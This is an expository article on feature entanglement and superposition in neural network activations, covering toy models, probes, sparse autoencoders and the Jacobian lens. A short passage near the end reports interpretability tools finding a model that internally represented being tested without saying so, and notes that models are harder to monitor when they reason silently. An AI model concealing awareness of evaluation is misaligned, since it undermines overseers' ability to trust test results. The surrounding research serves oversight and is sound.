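# Feature entanglement in neural network activations and how it is measured

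## What it means for features to be entangled

Features in an artificial neural network are entangled when they share the network's internal resources in a way that makes it impossible to read or change one feature independently of another. A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, such as "the text is in French" or "the picture contains a dog". Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, which studies how networks compute their outputs by examining their internal states, want to find, measure and sometimes alter individual features. Entanglement makes this harder, and some researchers suspect that it also causes networks to make mistakes.

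### Activations, features and directions

A network processes its input in layers. For each position in the input (in a language model, each word or piece of a word), a layer produces a list of numbers called the activation, which can be treated as a vector with one dimension per number. Transformers, the architecture behind current language models, keep a running vector for each position, called the residual stream. Their components read this vector and add their outputs to it, so the residual stream at any layer equals the initial encoding of the input plus everything the components so far have added (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026, *Understanding AI from the Inside*). Attention modules mostly carry information between positions. Multi-layer perceptrons (MLPs) work on one position at a time, and "neuron" in a language model usually means one of their hidden units.

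The usual picture of what an activation contains comes from Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, a study from the AI company Anthropic. Each feature has a fixed direction in activation space, and the activation is the sum of these directions, each scaled by the value of its feature:

h = f₁w₁ + f₂w₂ + … + fₙwₙ

Here h is the activation, fᵢ is the value of feature i on this input (zero if the feature is absent) and wᵢ is its feature direction. The standard example comes from word embeddings, the vectors that represent single words. Subtracting the vector for "man" from the vector for "king" and adding the vector for "woman" gives a result near "queen", as it would if gender had its own direction. The linear representation hypothesis is the general claim that networks store concepts this way. Barez and colleagues treat it as an approximation that holds in some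 settings, because other researchers have found features that span several dimensions or interact non-linearly. Any measure of entanglement that compares directions relies on this hypothesis.

Cosine similarity compares the directions of two vectors. It is their dot product divided by the product of their lengths, and it equals 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for vectors at right angles (orthogonal vectors) and −1 for opposite ones. Two feature directions overlap when their cosine similarity is not 0. A space of m dimensions can hold only m mutually orthogonal directions, but the number of nearly orthogonal directions it can hold grows exponentially with m. A network could therefore store far more features than it has dimensions if small overlaps did little harm. They do less harm when features are sparse, meaning that only a few are active on any one input. For example, few sentences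 are in French and few mention dogs, so an overlap between the features for French and for dogs would seldom matter.

### Four things that go by the name

In its oldest usage, entanglement refers to polysemantic neurons, which are single neurons that respond to several unrelated features. In the best-known example, a neuron in an image model fired for both cats' faces and car fronts, as Cammarata recounts in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an October 2026 essay from the interpretability company Goodfire. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) points out that the number of such neurons in a model depends partly on what counts as a single concept. It also depends on whether one looks at what makes a neuron fire or at what the neuron then does. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) describes a neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct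 that promotes the same word, "John", in two unrelated prompts, one about the password cracker John the Ripper and the other about the author of the fourth Gospel.

Other authors use "entangled" to mean that features have overlapping directions. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) calls any two feature directions entangled if they are not orthogonal. In word embeddings, for example, "doctor" minus "man" plus "woman" lands near "nurse", because a move along the gender direction also shifts the profession. *When Safety Speaks a Language* (2026) looks for entanglement between safety features and language-identity features using a sparse autoencoder, a model that learns to rebuild activations from a few active units out of a large set, each with its own direction. It counts how many units the two groups of features share, and separately computes how close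 the groups' directions are. These two scores can disagree, since groups with no unit in common can still have nearly the same directions.

Features can also be entangled in the data. December and Christmas appear in the same texts, and toxic text usually has negative sentiment. Such features tend to occur together whatever their directions are, so it is hard to tell from the activations which one a method has found. In *From Isolation to Entanglement*, Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025) built a dataset of sentences labeled for voice, tense, sentiment and domain, in which they can set how strongly two labels are correlated, for example positive sentiment and science. They trained probes, which are small classifiers that learn to predict a named property from activations. The probes identified the concepts about equally well up to a correlation of roughly 0.5, and less well above it.

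In the remaining sense, which concerns control, two features are entangled if it is impossible to change one without changing the other. For example, *SAEBench* (2025), a set of tests for sparse autoencoders, includes a test of whether one can make a model place Paris in Japan while it still completes "People in Paris speak" with "French". The test comes from *RAVEL* (2024), which evaluates whether a method can find a feature that encodes one attribute of a thing separately from its other attributes.

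These four do not always go together. *Superposition Without Interference?* (Miller, Draye and Schölkopf, 2026) proves a link between overlap and control in an idealised model. It compares the model's actual output with the output that a perfectly isolated change to one feature would give. If feature values are sparse, independent and centred on zero, the average squared difference between the two outputs has an upper limit proportional to the mean squared overlap between feature directions. Removing the overlap therefore removes the difference, but a large overlap need not produce a large difference.

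Mueller and colleagues found that most of the units in their sparse autoencoders predicted just one concept, so the concepts looked well separated by the usual correlational scores. They then tried steering, which changes a model's behaviour by adding or removing a direction in its activations. Steering the best unit for one concept often affected several others too, so a score for one kind of entanglement is not necessarily a good measure of another.

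### Polysemantic neurons without overlapping directions

*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a survey by Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), includes a small example of how much two of these senses can differ. A layer has two neurons and two features, with each feature stored on its own neuron. The feature directions are (1, 0) and (0, 1), and each neuron responds to one feature.

Rotating both directions by 45 degrees makes them roughly (0.71, 0.71) and (−0.71, 0.71). The first neuron's activation is then 0.71(f₁ − f₂) and the second's is 0.71(f₁ + f₂). Each neuron responds to both features, so someone who inspected the neurons one at a time would call both polysemantic. But the dot product of the two directions is still −0.5 + 0.5 = 0, so each feature can be read and changed separately. Multiplying each neuron's activation by 0.71 and adding the results gives f₁ alone, and moving the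 activations along f₁'s direction raises f₁ without changing f₂.

Polysemanticity depends on the choice of coordinate axes, so rotating the axes can change it without changing the overlap between features, which depends on the angles between feature directions. The axes are meaningful inside an MLP because its activation function acts on each neuron separately. Elhage and colleagues call such axes a privileged basis. The residual stream has no privileged basis, so it makes little sense to ask whether one of its coordinates is polysemantic.

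If a layer represents more features than it has neurons, which is called superposition, some of its neurons must be polysemantic, meaning that they take part in several features. Many researchers have therefore treated superposition and polysemanticity as the same idea, which the forum post *Superposition is not “just” neuron polysemanticity* criticizes. Superposition is only one explanation for polysemantic neurons. Another is that correlated features share a neuron, and polysemantic neurons can arise even in networks with more neurons than features.

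### Superposition and the reading of a feature

Superposition, loosely, means that a network represents more features than it has dimensions. Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026), in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, give a stricter definition in two parts, which Shi and colleagues adopt. A set of features is in superposition if:

1. every feature in the set has a direction that overlaps with the direction of at least one other feature in the set, and
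2. a single decoder recovers the value of every feature in the set to within a stated tolerance.

A decoder is any rule that takes the activation h and returns estimates of the feature values. R² measures how well it recovers a feature, and equals 1 minus the ratio of the decoder's mean squared error to the feature's variance. An R² of 1 means perfect recovery, and an R² of 0 means that the decoder does no better than always guessing the feature's average. The overlap condition rules out the rotated pair above. The recovery condition rules out features that the network has merged so that no decoder can separate them, such as two features on exactly the same direction, where an activation of 1 could come from either. Prieto and colleagues call superposition linear when a linear decoder (a weighted sum plus a constant) meets the tolerance, and non-linear when only some other decoder does.

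In a toy model, the experimenter can check both conditions because they chose the features and can inspect their directions. In a large language model, researchers must first estimate the directions, and Barez and colleagues stress that superposition in these models remains a hypothesis.

The effect of overlap on a reading follows from the formula for h. Let r stand for whatever part of the activation the listed features do not account for, and suppose that someone reads feature i by taking the dot product of the activation with a readout direction vᵢ. Then:

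vᵢ·h = (vᵢ·wᵢ)fᵢ + Σ(vᵢ·wⱼ)fⱼ + vᵢ·r

where the sum runs over every feature j other than i. The term with fᵢ is the signal. The sum is interference, the false signal that other active features add to the reading, and the last term is the remainder. If feature j has the value 2 and its direction has a dot product of 0.3 with the readout direction, it adds 0.6 to the reading of feature i, even on an input where feature i is absent.

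Interference occurs only when an overlapping feature is active, so sparsity makes it rare without changing the angles between features. It also depends on the readout direction, which need not equal the feature direction. For example, two features at 60 degrees in a plane overlap heavily, but a readout perpendicular to the second feature's direction picks up the first and nothing of the second. When features outnumber dimensions, no set of linear readouts can remove the interference from all of them at once, so the remaining option is a non-linear decoder.

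### Two features in one dimension

In the smallest example of entanglement, Shi and colleagues store two features in a single number, h = f₁ − f₂. Each feature is either 0 or 1 and is active with probability p, independently of the other. The decoder estimates f₁ as ReLU(h) and f₂ as ReLU(−h), where the ReLU function leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into 0.

| f₁, f₂ | h | Decoder's estimate | Probability at p = 0.05 |
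|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0, 0 | 90.25% |
| 1, 0 | 1 | 1, 0 | 4.75% |
| 0, 1 | −1 | 0, 1 | 4.75% |
| 1, 1 | 0 | 0, 0 | 0.25% |

The decoder fails only when both features are active. They cancel, and it misses both. That happens with probability p², which is therefore the mean squared error for each feature. The variance of each feature is p(1 − p), so

R² = 1 − p²/(p(1 − p)) = 1 − p/(1 − p)

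This is about 0.95 at p = 0.05 and approaches 1 as the features become rarer. It falls to 0.75 at p = 0.2 and to zero at p = 0.5.

The best linear decoder reaches an R² of 0.5 for any value of p, because half of the variance of h comes from the other feature and a linear function cannot set negative inputs to zero. Someone who tested this network with a linear probe would conclude that it represents each feature poorly, even though a ReLU recovers both almost perfectly.

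Sharing the dimension also lowers the error. A network that stored only feature 1 and always output 0 for feature 2 would have a total squared error of p, compared with 2p² for the shared version. At p = 0.05, these errors are 0.05 and 0.005.

The two feature directions here have a cosine similarity of −1. The ReLU decoder can still read both features nearly as well as possible, but they can't be changed independently. If feature 1 is active and someone switches on feature 2 by adding its direction, h goes from 1 to 0 and the decoder detects neither feature. The features are therefore badly entangled as measured by cosine similarity, hardly entangled as measured by ReLU readout, and completely entangled for anyone who wants to edit one while the other is active. A claim about entanglement means little unless it specifies the features, the input distribution, and the decoder (or, for control,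 the intervention).

### Entanglement and reliability

The example also suggests why entanglement might matter for behaviour. All the failures occur on inputs where two normally separate features appear together, and they become common if p rises after training. This raises the question of whether real networks also behave less reliably when their features are more entangled. Reliable behaviour here means answering ordinary inputs correctly, resisting adversarial examples (inputs with small changes chosen to cause an error), and allowing interventions that alter only their target.

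To show convincingly that entanglement causes a network's failures, a study needs an entanglement score for features that the network demonstrably has, and a separate measure of failure. If the score itself counts side effects, it will correlate with side effects by construction. The study would also have to rule out other explanations for a correlation, since a larger model may have less overlap and fewer errors without one causing the other. Better evidence would come from an experiment that changes the overlap, leaves the rest of the network as it was and counts the failures again. Shi and colleagues make a related distinction between showing that some decoder can read a feature and showing that the network's behaviour depends on it. A feature that the network never uses can be highly entangled without causing a mistake.

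There are three competing views of feature entanglement. One, which grew out of the work of Elhage and colleagues, is that overlap lets a network represent more features but causes interference, which can lead to errors. Prieto and colleagues argue that overlap is organised, because training can arrange features that occur together so that they reinforce each other's readings, while non-linear functions remove much of the harmful interference. Cammarata argues that much apparent entanglement comes from weak tools and fixable flaws in older architectures, and that most neurons in modern models have one main function. In a companion paper, Tigges and colleagues add that few neurons matter at any one moment, since switching off the weakest 92% of neuron activations in one model raised its prediction error by only 2.9%. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) applied the same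 limit on added error to 23 open models and found that larger models need a smaller share of their neurons for each token (a word or piece of a word), but more neurons in total.

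## How features are identified in a language model

To measure how entangled a language model's features are, researchers must first find candidate features and estimate a direction for each. Any error in these estimates carries over into the entanglement score. Researchers can find candidates by looking for a property they have specified in advance, using an algorithm to find directions that can be combined to reconstruct the activations, or searching for directions that affect the model's output.

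### Probes and differences in means

To find a direction for "the text is in French", a researcher collects activations h from French texts and from other texts. A linear probe fits a weight vector v and a constant c so that v·h + c is high for French and low for everything else. The researcher then tests the probe on new texts. A simpler method, the difference in means, subtracts the average activation on the other texts from the average activation on the French texts.

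A probe's weights give a direction for reading out a feature, whereas the difference in means estimates the feature's own direction. If two features are 60 degrees apart in a plane, their cosine similarity is 0.5, but the probes that avoid all interference between them are 120 degrees apart, with a cosine similarity of −0.5. In this case, comparing probe weights instead of feature directions reverses the sign of the measured similarity.

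Differences in means misestimate feature directions when features are correlated in the data. Suppose that 70% of the French texts are formal and only 20% of the other texts are. If activations are sums of feature directions, the difference in means equals the French direction plus 0.5 times the formality direction. Even if the model stores the two features at right angles and with equal lengths, this difference has a cosine similarity of about 0.45 with the formality direction, entirely because of the choice of texts.

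Probes also depend on the texts used for comparison. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a probe for politicians. If the dataset contains only people's names, the probe cannot distinguish a feature for politicians from one for politics in general. If it contains politicians' names and random words, the probe may find a feature for people.

Even a well-designed probe shows only that the activations contain the information it looks for. Much of the probing research between 2016 and 2019 catalogued what activations contain, and Barez and colleagues urge caution in drawing conclusions from such findings. Shi and colleagues point out that many properties of the input are linearly readable even in networks with random weights. A probe can therefore succeed on a property that the trained network never uses.

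A supervised method can go further when researchers already know which properties a task involves. Shi and colleagues describe a study by Makelov and colleagues in which GPT-2 small, an early language model, had to choose which of two names correctly completes a sentence. Makelov and colleagues computed a difference-in-means vector for each value of each relevant property, then rebuilt the activations from these vectors. The rebuilt activations preserved the model's performance, and removing them destroyed it. Editing two of the vectors had the same effect as changing the names in the prompt. This is strong evidence, but only for the properties the researchers supplied. The method would also miss a property that changes the spread of the activations without changing their average.

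### Sparse probing

An ordinary probe can draw on every neuron in a layer, so it does not show where a feature is stored. Gurnee and colleagues limited each probe to at most k neurons, chosen to predict the feature as well as possible, and repeated this for smaller values of k, down to a single neuron. For small k, they could prove they had found the best set. They tested more than 100 features in seven Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters.

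Researchers looked in the early layers for neurons that detect 21 compound words, such as "social security", whose meaning differs from that of their parts. Many single neurons separated a compound almost perfectly from word pairs that shared only one of its words, but on a wider range of text they also fired for many unrelated phrases. No single neuron reliably detected "social security", but the summed activations of three neurons separated it almost perfectly from every other word combination in the data. Each neuron responded to a different set of unrelated phrases, so only "social security" activated all three.

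Gurnee and colleagues described their findings on compound words as the first example of superposition among neurons in a real language model. Compound words suit superposition because only one can occur at a given position, so their features are never active together. But the researchers did not count features, so they did not show that the layer held more features than it had neurons. A probe can also need several neurons because its feature is a combination of simpler ones. For example, a feature for living female footballers could combine separate neurons for living people, women and football.

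In the middle layers, by contrast, some neurons seemed to respond to just one kind of context, such as French text or code in the programming language Go. To check whether the models used these neurons, Gurnee and colleagues fixed one at zero and measured the increase in the model's prediction error, or loss. Removing the French neuron raised the loss on French text by 8% in the 70-million-parameter model, but by only 0.2% in the 6.9-billion-parameter model. The loss on other kinds of text was nearly unchanged.

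The larger model has about 44 times as many neurons, and removing one had an effect 40 times smaller. Larger models may spread the work over more neurons, which would explain the difference, but two models are too few to establish this. The comparison does show that a neuron can be a good detector of a feature and still have little effect on the model's output.

The study also shows how easily a neuron can seem to respond to only one feature when it responds to more. One neuron scored above 0.95 as a detector of scientific paper titles on F1, a measure of classification accuracy with a maximum of 1. But less than half of its activations were on titles, and the rest were on section headings. Headings hardly affected the score because they were so rare in the comparison texts.

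### How a sparse autoencoder works

A probe finds only the features that researchers choose to look for, whereas a sparse autoencoder (SAE) learns its own set of directions from unlabeled activations. Older methods such as principal component analysis return at most as many directions as the space has dimensions, which is too few if the layer is in superposition. An SAE can learn many times more directions than that. Shi and colleagues, among others, call an SAE's units latents because it is an open question whether they match the network's features.

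For an activation h, an SAE with N latents works as follows:

1. The encoder takes the dot product of h with a learned vector uᵢ for each latent and adds a learned constant bᵢ.
2. A ReLU turns the result into the latent's activation, zᵢ = ReLU(uᵢ·h + bᵢ).
3. The decoder rebuilds the activation as a weighted sum of learned directions, ĥ = c + z₁d₁ + … + z_N d_N, where c is a learned constant vector.
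4. Training adjusts all the learned quantities to reduce the average of the loss, ‖h − ĥ‖² + λ(z₁ + … + z_N).

The loss has a reconstruction term, which is the squared distance between the activation and its reconstruction, and a sparsity term, which penalizes latent activity. This form assumes that each direction dᵢ has length 1. Otherwise the SAE could lower the penalty by shrinking the latents and lengthening the directions. The names "encoder" and "decoder" can be confusing because the SAE's encoder estimates feature values from an activation, which a decoder does in the definition of superposition. The SAE's decoder supplies the candidate feature directions.

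Researchers choose the number of latents (the width) and the sparsity level, which λ controls. A higher λ leaves fewer latents active and makes the reconstruction worse. It also lowers the values of the latents that stay active, an effect researchers call shrinkage. If a single latent points in the right direction and the activation has length a along it, the loss is (a − z)² + λz, where z is the latent's value. This loss is smallest at z = a − λ/2, so with a = 3 and λ = 1, the latent's value is 2.5 instead of 3.

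In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) applied this method to Claude 3 Sonnet, then one of Anthropic's production models. They trained SAEs with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million latents on the residual stream at the model's middle layer. On average, fewer than 300 latents were active on a token, and the reconstructions explained at least 65% of the variance of the activations. The unexplained part belongs to the remainder r in the formula for interference, and comparing latents gives no information about it.

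Templeton and colleagues tested some of the latents in two ways. They checked what a latent responded to by having another model, Claude 3 Opus, rate how well a description of the latent matched the text that activated it. One latent, for example, responded to mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge. They checked what a latent did by changing its activation and observing the model's output. The two tests can give different results, because a latent may match its description well and still have little effect on behaviour.

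### Variants and scale

Later designs change how the SAE enforces sparsity. A TopK SAE keeps the k highest latents on each input and sets the rest to zero. The researcher chooses the number of active latents, so the loss no longer needs a penalty that shrinks their values. A BatchTopK SAE applies the limit to a whole batch of inputs, so a complicated input can use more latents than a simple one. In a JumpReLU SAE, each latent has its own learned threshold and stays at zero below it.

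Matryoshka SAEs address absorption, in which a specialised latent takes over some of the cases that belong to a general one. This can happen because training for sparsity favours using one latent even where two would be more accurate. A Matryoshka SAE orders its latents and trains nested groups of them, for example the first thousand and the first ten thousand, to rebuild the activation without the rest. The early latents tend to stay general because the smaller groups have no later latents to cover special cases.

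The largest SAEs have millions of latents, but many of them never fire. Templeton and colleagues counted a latent as dead if it stayed inactive over 10 million tokens. In their experiment, 2% of latents were dead in the smallest SAE and 65% in the largest, which left about 12 million in use. Shi and colleagues report that only 7% of latents were dead in a TopK SAE with 16 million latents, trained on OpenAI's GPT-4. Its training included an extra loss term that trains the dead latents. Making Google DeepMind's Gemma Scope, a public collection of more than 400 SAEs for its Gemma 2 models, took over 20% as much computing power as training GPT-3.

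The width of an SAE is not a count of the network's features. Gemma Scope cautions that many latents probably overlap, and that 30 million latents would not establish 30 million features. If two latents represent the same feature, a measure of overlap between latents will count that feature as entangled with itself.

Training an SAE to reconstruct activations can also lead it to use many latents for directions that barely affect the model's output, because squared error gives most weight to directions along which the activations vary a lot. Shi and colleagues found that an ordinary SAE devoted 593 latents to the region around one such direction. Replacing the activations along this direction with those from other inputs, at every token after the first, barely changed the model's output. An SAE trained to preserve the model's later activations and output devoted only two latents to it.

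### The Jacobian lens

Another way to find directions is to start from the model's output. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, a July 2026 paper from Anthropic, introduced the Jacobian lens, which assigns a direction to each token in the model's vocabulary. A small change to the residual stream at some layer changes the residual stream at the final layer, both at the same position and at later ones. The Jacobian is the matrix of derivatives that describes this effect. Averaged over positions and a thousand prompts, it gives one matrix per layer:

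J_ℓ = average of ∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t, for all positions t′ ≥ t

The model computes a score for each token by multiplying its final residual stream by a matrix W_U. The rows of the product W_U J_ℓ are the lens directions for layer ℓ. Each row corresponds to one token and gives the direction of change at that layer that would, on average, most increase the token's score at the current position or a later one. Averaging over many contexts separates what generally makes the model more likely to produce a word from effects specific to one prompt.

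The vocabulary has more tokens than the residual stream has dimensions, so the lens directions overlap and there are many ways to write an activation as a combination of them. The researchers therefore looked for combinations of just a few directions, with no negative weights. They used this method to split concept vectors into a lens part and a remainder. To get the vector for a concept, they recorded the activation of Claude Sonnet 4.5 just before it answered "Tell me about" that concept, and subtracted the average over 100 other concepts. The lens part, which approximated this vector with 16 lens directions, accounted for a median of only 6–7% of its variance.

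The experiment then compared how the two parts of a concept vector affect the model's answers. The researchers asked the model to think of an item in a category, such as a sport, and name it. Before it answered, they swapped its choice for an item outside its ten most likely answers. Swapping only the lens parts of the two concept vectors put the new item in the model's top five answers on 59% of trials. Swapping only the remainders, scaled to the same size, did so on 5% of trials, and swapping the lens directions themselves did so on 88%.

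Part of this result is built into the method, which chooses lens directions for their effect on the model's output. A second experiment provides stronger evidence. To complete "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", a model has to identify the animal as a spider but doesn't have to output the word. When the researchers exchanged the lens directions for "spider" and "ant", the top answer changed from 8 to 6. They repeated this kind of test on 90 prompts, using differences in means to represent the unstated concepts. Exchanging the lens parts of these representations, which held roughly 10–15% of the variance, produced the answer for the new concept on 61% of trials. Exchanging the remainders did so on 28% of trials, and on only 6% when the researchers also prevented the remainders from changing the lens directions later in the network.

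This means that the cosine similarity of two concept vectors may mostly reflect parts that have little effect on the model's answer. As a measure of entanglement, it could greatly overstate or understate how much the parts that do affect the answer overlap.

The lens covers only concepts that correspond to single tokens, and it gives mostly noise in about the first third of the layers. *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper* calls it an imperfect approximation but says it could become a standard auditing tool. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, report that some positions contribute very noisy derivatives to the average. Their J++ lens sorts activations into clusters, fits a Jacobian to each, and gives little weight to the clusters that produce poor readings. It finds the intermediate concepts in a model's reasoning more reliably than the original lens does.

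### From readable to causally used

These methods support different claims about a feature. Shi and colleagues distinguish six:

| Claim about a feature | What the evidence has to show |
|---|---|
| Represented | Some decoder predicts the feature better than a guess made without the activation |
| Readable | A stated type of decoder recovers its value to within a stated tolerance |
| Identified | The estimated direction is the network's own, apart from its sign and scale |
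| Substitutable | The model behaves the same when a reconstruction replaces the activation |
| Causally used | Changing the feature changes behaviour through the route that the researchers propose |
| Mechanistically explained | The account predicts the results of changes that played no part in fitting it |

A successful probe shows that a feature can be read from the network's activations. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) finds directions that may be the ones the network uses to represent features, but good reconstruction does not prove that they are. Swapping lens directions or switching off the French neuron tests whether the network uses a feature to compute its output.

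A claim lower in the table does not always imply the ones above it. For example, the mixed direction for French and formality predicts French fairly well, and adding it to an activation could make the model write French, but it is not the network's direction for French. A successful steering experiment is therefore weak evidence that someone has identified a feature. A later layer can also use a feature whose value no decoder recovers very accurately.

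Whether a model uses a feature also depends on the task. In another experiment with the Jacobian lens, Claude Sonnet 4.5 read passages in languages such as Spanish. The name of the language was about equally readable with the lens whether the model had to name the language, name a famous author who wrote in it, or continue the passage. Swapping the lens directions for "Spanish" and "French" changed the language the model named and changed the author from Gabriel García Márquez to Victor Hugo, but the model still continued the passage in Spanish.

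Different measures of entanglement depend on different claims from this list. Cosine similarity between feature directions is meaningful only if the network actually uses those directions. Changing one feature and counting the effects on others partly avoids this problem, but the results still depend on which direction the researchers chose to change.

### Where the field stands

Two leading industry teams have moved away from trying to explain networks completely. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced in December 2025 that it had turned from ambitious reverse-engineering to solving specific safety problems. Anthropic's team followed a year later. Its main goal had been to understand networks fully by breaking them into interpretable components and describing how these interact. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey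 (2026) explains that the team now favours work likely to help safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, alongside research that describes models at other levels of abstraction. One reason is that newer models can do more of their reasoning without writing it down, which makes them harder to monitor through their text. Another is the growing need to investigate cases where models have misbehaved.

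Researchers disagree about whether they need learned directions. Goodfire argues for reading individual neurons, which would make the search much simpler. But in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, the forum writer testingthewaters (2026) objects that nobody outside the leading companies knows whether Goodfire's argument applies to those companies' unpublished architectures.

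Other new tools translate activations into sentences. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained one copy of a language model to describe an activation in words and another to rebuild the activation from the description. Anthropic used the method to examine Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, and found cases in which the model represented its situation as a test without mentioning this in its output. The descriptions are easier to read than a list of latents, but they do not give each feature a direction, so they cannot replace probes or SAEs for measuring overlap.

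## The view that overlap is a cost and a source of error

On the oldest of the three views, interference is a drawback of representing more features than a network has dimensions. The network makes mistakes when the interference from its active features adds up to more than its non-linear functions can remove.

Elhage and colleagues hypothesize that real networks are "noisily simulating larger, highly sparse networks". These imaginary networks have a neuron for every feature and no interference. On this view, errors from interference are failures of the simulation. Their evidence comes from very small networks, and they say it is very unclear how much of it generalizes to real ones.

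### The 2022 toy model

The toy model has to pass a list of feature values through a layer with too few dimensions and then recover the list. An input consists of n feature values, f₁ to fₙ. Each value is 0 with probability S, called the sparsity, and otherwise a random number between 0 and 1. The network has two steps:

1. The encoder computes the activation h = f₁w₁ + … + fₙwₙ, which has only m dimensions, with m smaller than n. This is the bottleneck.
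2. The decoder estimates each feature as ReLU(wᵢ·h + bᵢ), where bᵢ is a learned constant called the bias.

The decoder is tied, so it reads each feature along the same direction the encoder writes it. Training adjusts the directions and biases to reduce the average of Σ Iᵢ(fᵢ − f̂ᵢ)², where f̂ᵢ is the estimate of feature i and Iᵢ is its importance. The researchers choose the importances, which stand for how much each feature would help a real network's predictions.

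Elhage and colleagues first trained a version without the ReLU. Its loss behaves like the sum of two terms:

Σ Iᵢ(1 − ‖wᵢ‖²)² + Σ Iⱼ(wⱼ·wᵢ)²

where the second sum runs over all pairs of different features. The first term falls as the network represents more features, and the second rises as their directions overlap. In this linear network, an extra overlapping feature never reduces the total, so the network stores the m most important features at right angles and drops the rest.

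A network with a ReLU can store more features than it has dimensions when the features are sparse. With five features of varying importance and two dimensions, the network stored only the two most important features when every feature was always active. At 80% sparsity, it stored the four most important as two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five in a pentagon.

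### How the network filters small interference

Sparsity helps because it leaves most inputs with at most one active feature. With five features, two or more are active on 8% of inputs at 90% sparsity, and on only 0.1% at 99%. The network can therefore do well by handling inputs with one active feature correctly.

Suppose only feature i is active, with a value of 1. The estimate of feature j is then ReLU(wⱼ·wᵢ + bⱼ), which should be 0. If the dot product is negative, the ReLU removes the interference even with a bias of zero. If it is positive but small, a negative bias can push the sum below zero.

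For example, suppose two directions have length 1 and a dot product of 0.2. When feature 1 is active, the readings before the bias are 1 and 0.2. A bias of −0.2 turns them into 0.8 and 0, which removes the interference but also shrinks the signal. Lengthening both directions until their squared length is 1.25 and their dot product is 0.25 can compensate for this. With a bias of −0.25, the estimates are then exactly 1 and 0.

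This filter introduces errors. If feature 1 has a value of 0.5, the network estimates it as 0.375, and it estimates any value up to 0.2 as 0. If both features have a value of 1, the network estimates each as 1.25.

In *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition*, Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues (2026) studied when the same kind of decoder identifies exactly which features are active, if each feature is either 0 or 1. In one example, 50 features share 25 dimensions and every pair of directions has a dot product of 1/7 or −1/7. Six active features can therefore add at most 6/7 to the reading of an inactive one. A bias of −6/7 cancels this, and every active feature in the example still gives a positive result. That result depends on the signs of the dot products, because five other active features could also lower an active feature's reading from 1 to 2/7, which is less than the bias subtracts.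 By their theorem, the decoder identifies the active features correctly for every possible input in this arrangement only if at most three are active.

### Dedicated, shared and dropped features

To find out when features share a dimension, Elhage and colleagues trained networks with two features and one dimension. They fixed the importance of feature 1 at 1 and varied the importance of feature 2 from 0.1 to 10. They also varied how often the features were active, from always to 1% of the time. Depending on these settings, the network stored only feature 1, only feature 2, or both in opposite directions, with sharp boundaries between these outcomes.

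A simplified calculation shows why. Take the binary features and ReLU decoder from the earlier two-feature example, with each feature active with probability p, and give feature 2 an importance of I. The average losses are:

- Ip if the network drops feature 2
- p if it drops feature 1
- (1 + I)p² if they share the dimension, since the decoder then fails only when both are active.

Sharing is best when p is below both I/(1 + I) and 1/(1 + I). If the features are equally important, p has to be below 0.5. If feature 2 is a tenth as important, p has to be below about 0.09, and above that, dropping feature 2 gives a lower loss. The loss of each arrangement changes smoothly with p, but the best arrangement switches abruptly where two loss curves cross. Elhage and colleagues call this a phase change, by analogy with the freezing of water.

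"Toy Models of Superposition" reports the same kind of switch with five equally important features in two dimensions. When all five were equally sparse, the best arrangement was a pentagon. When one feature was about 2.5 times rarer than the others, the best arrangement became two pairs of opposite directions, and the network dropped the rare feature.

The conditions are somewhat different in a related model by Scherlis and colleagues, as described by Shi and colleagues. In that model, sharing is worthwhile only for features of intermediate importance with kurtosis above 3. Kurtosis measures how much of a variable's spread comes from rare, large values, and is 3 for a normal distribution. Sparse features tend to have high kurtosis, which explains why sparsity encourages sharing.

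A network also has to compute with its features, so Elhage and colleagues trained a second kind of toy model to output the absolute value of each feature. Without sharing, this takes two ReLU neurons per feature. When features were sparse, the networks learned to share neurons between them, and some neurons cancelled the interference that others caused. But computing new features requires a wider network than storing them does. Shi and colleagues report a proof by Adler and Shavit about N yes-or-no features, each true when two given inputs are both active. Storing the N answers takes a width of order log N, while a network design that can compute any such set of features needs a width of at least order √(N log N), if its depth and numerical precision are fixed.

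### Why overlap is unavoidable

With more features than dimensions, no arrangement of the directions removes all overlap, and there is an exact lower limit on the total. For n directions of length 1 in m dimensions, with n larger than m:

Σ (wᵢ·wⱼ)² ≥ n(n − m)/m

where the sum runs over all ordered pairs of different features. The proof that Shi and colleagues outline has four steps:

1. Write all the dot products in an n × n matrix. Its diagonal entries are 1, so they add up to n.
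2. Because the directions lie in m dimensions, the matrix has at most m non-zero eigenvalues, and these also add up to n.
3. The sum of the squares of all the entries equals the sum of the squared eigenvalues. This is smallest when m eigenvalues all equal n/m, which gives n²/m.
4. The diagonal contributes n to this sum, so the other entries contribute at least n²/m − n, which equals n(n − m)/m.

Dividing by the number of ordered pairs, n(n − 1), gives a lower limit on the average squared overlap. The largest overlap cannot be smaller than the average, which gives the Welch bound:

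max |wᵢ·wⱼ| ≥ √((n − m)/(m(n − 1)))

When n is much larger than m, this lower bound is close to 1/√m. For 10,000 features in 1,000 dimensions, some pair must have an overlap of at least 0.03. That is small, but each feature overlaps with thousands of others, and its squared overlaps with them add up to at least 9 on average, compared with 1 for its overlap with itself.

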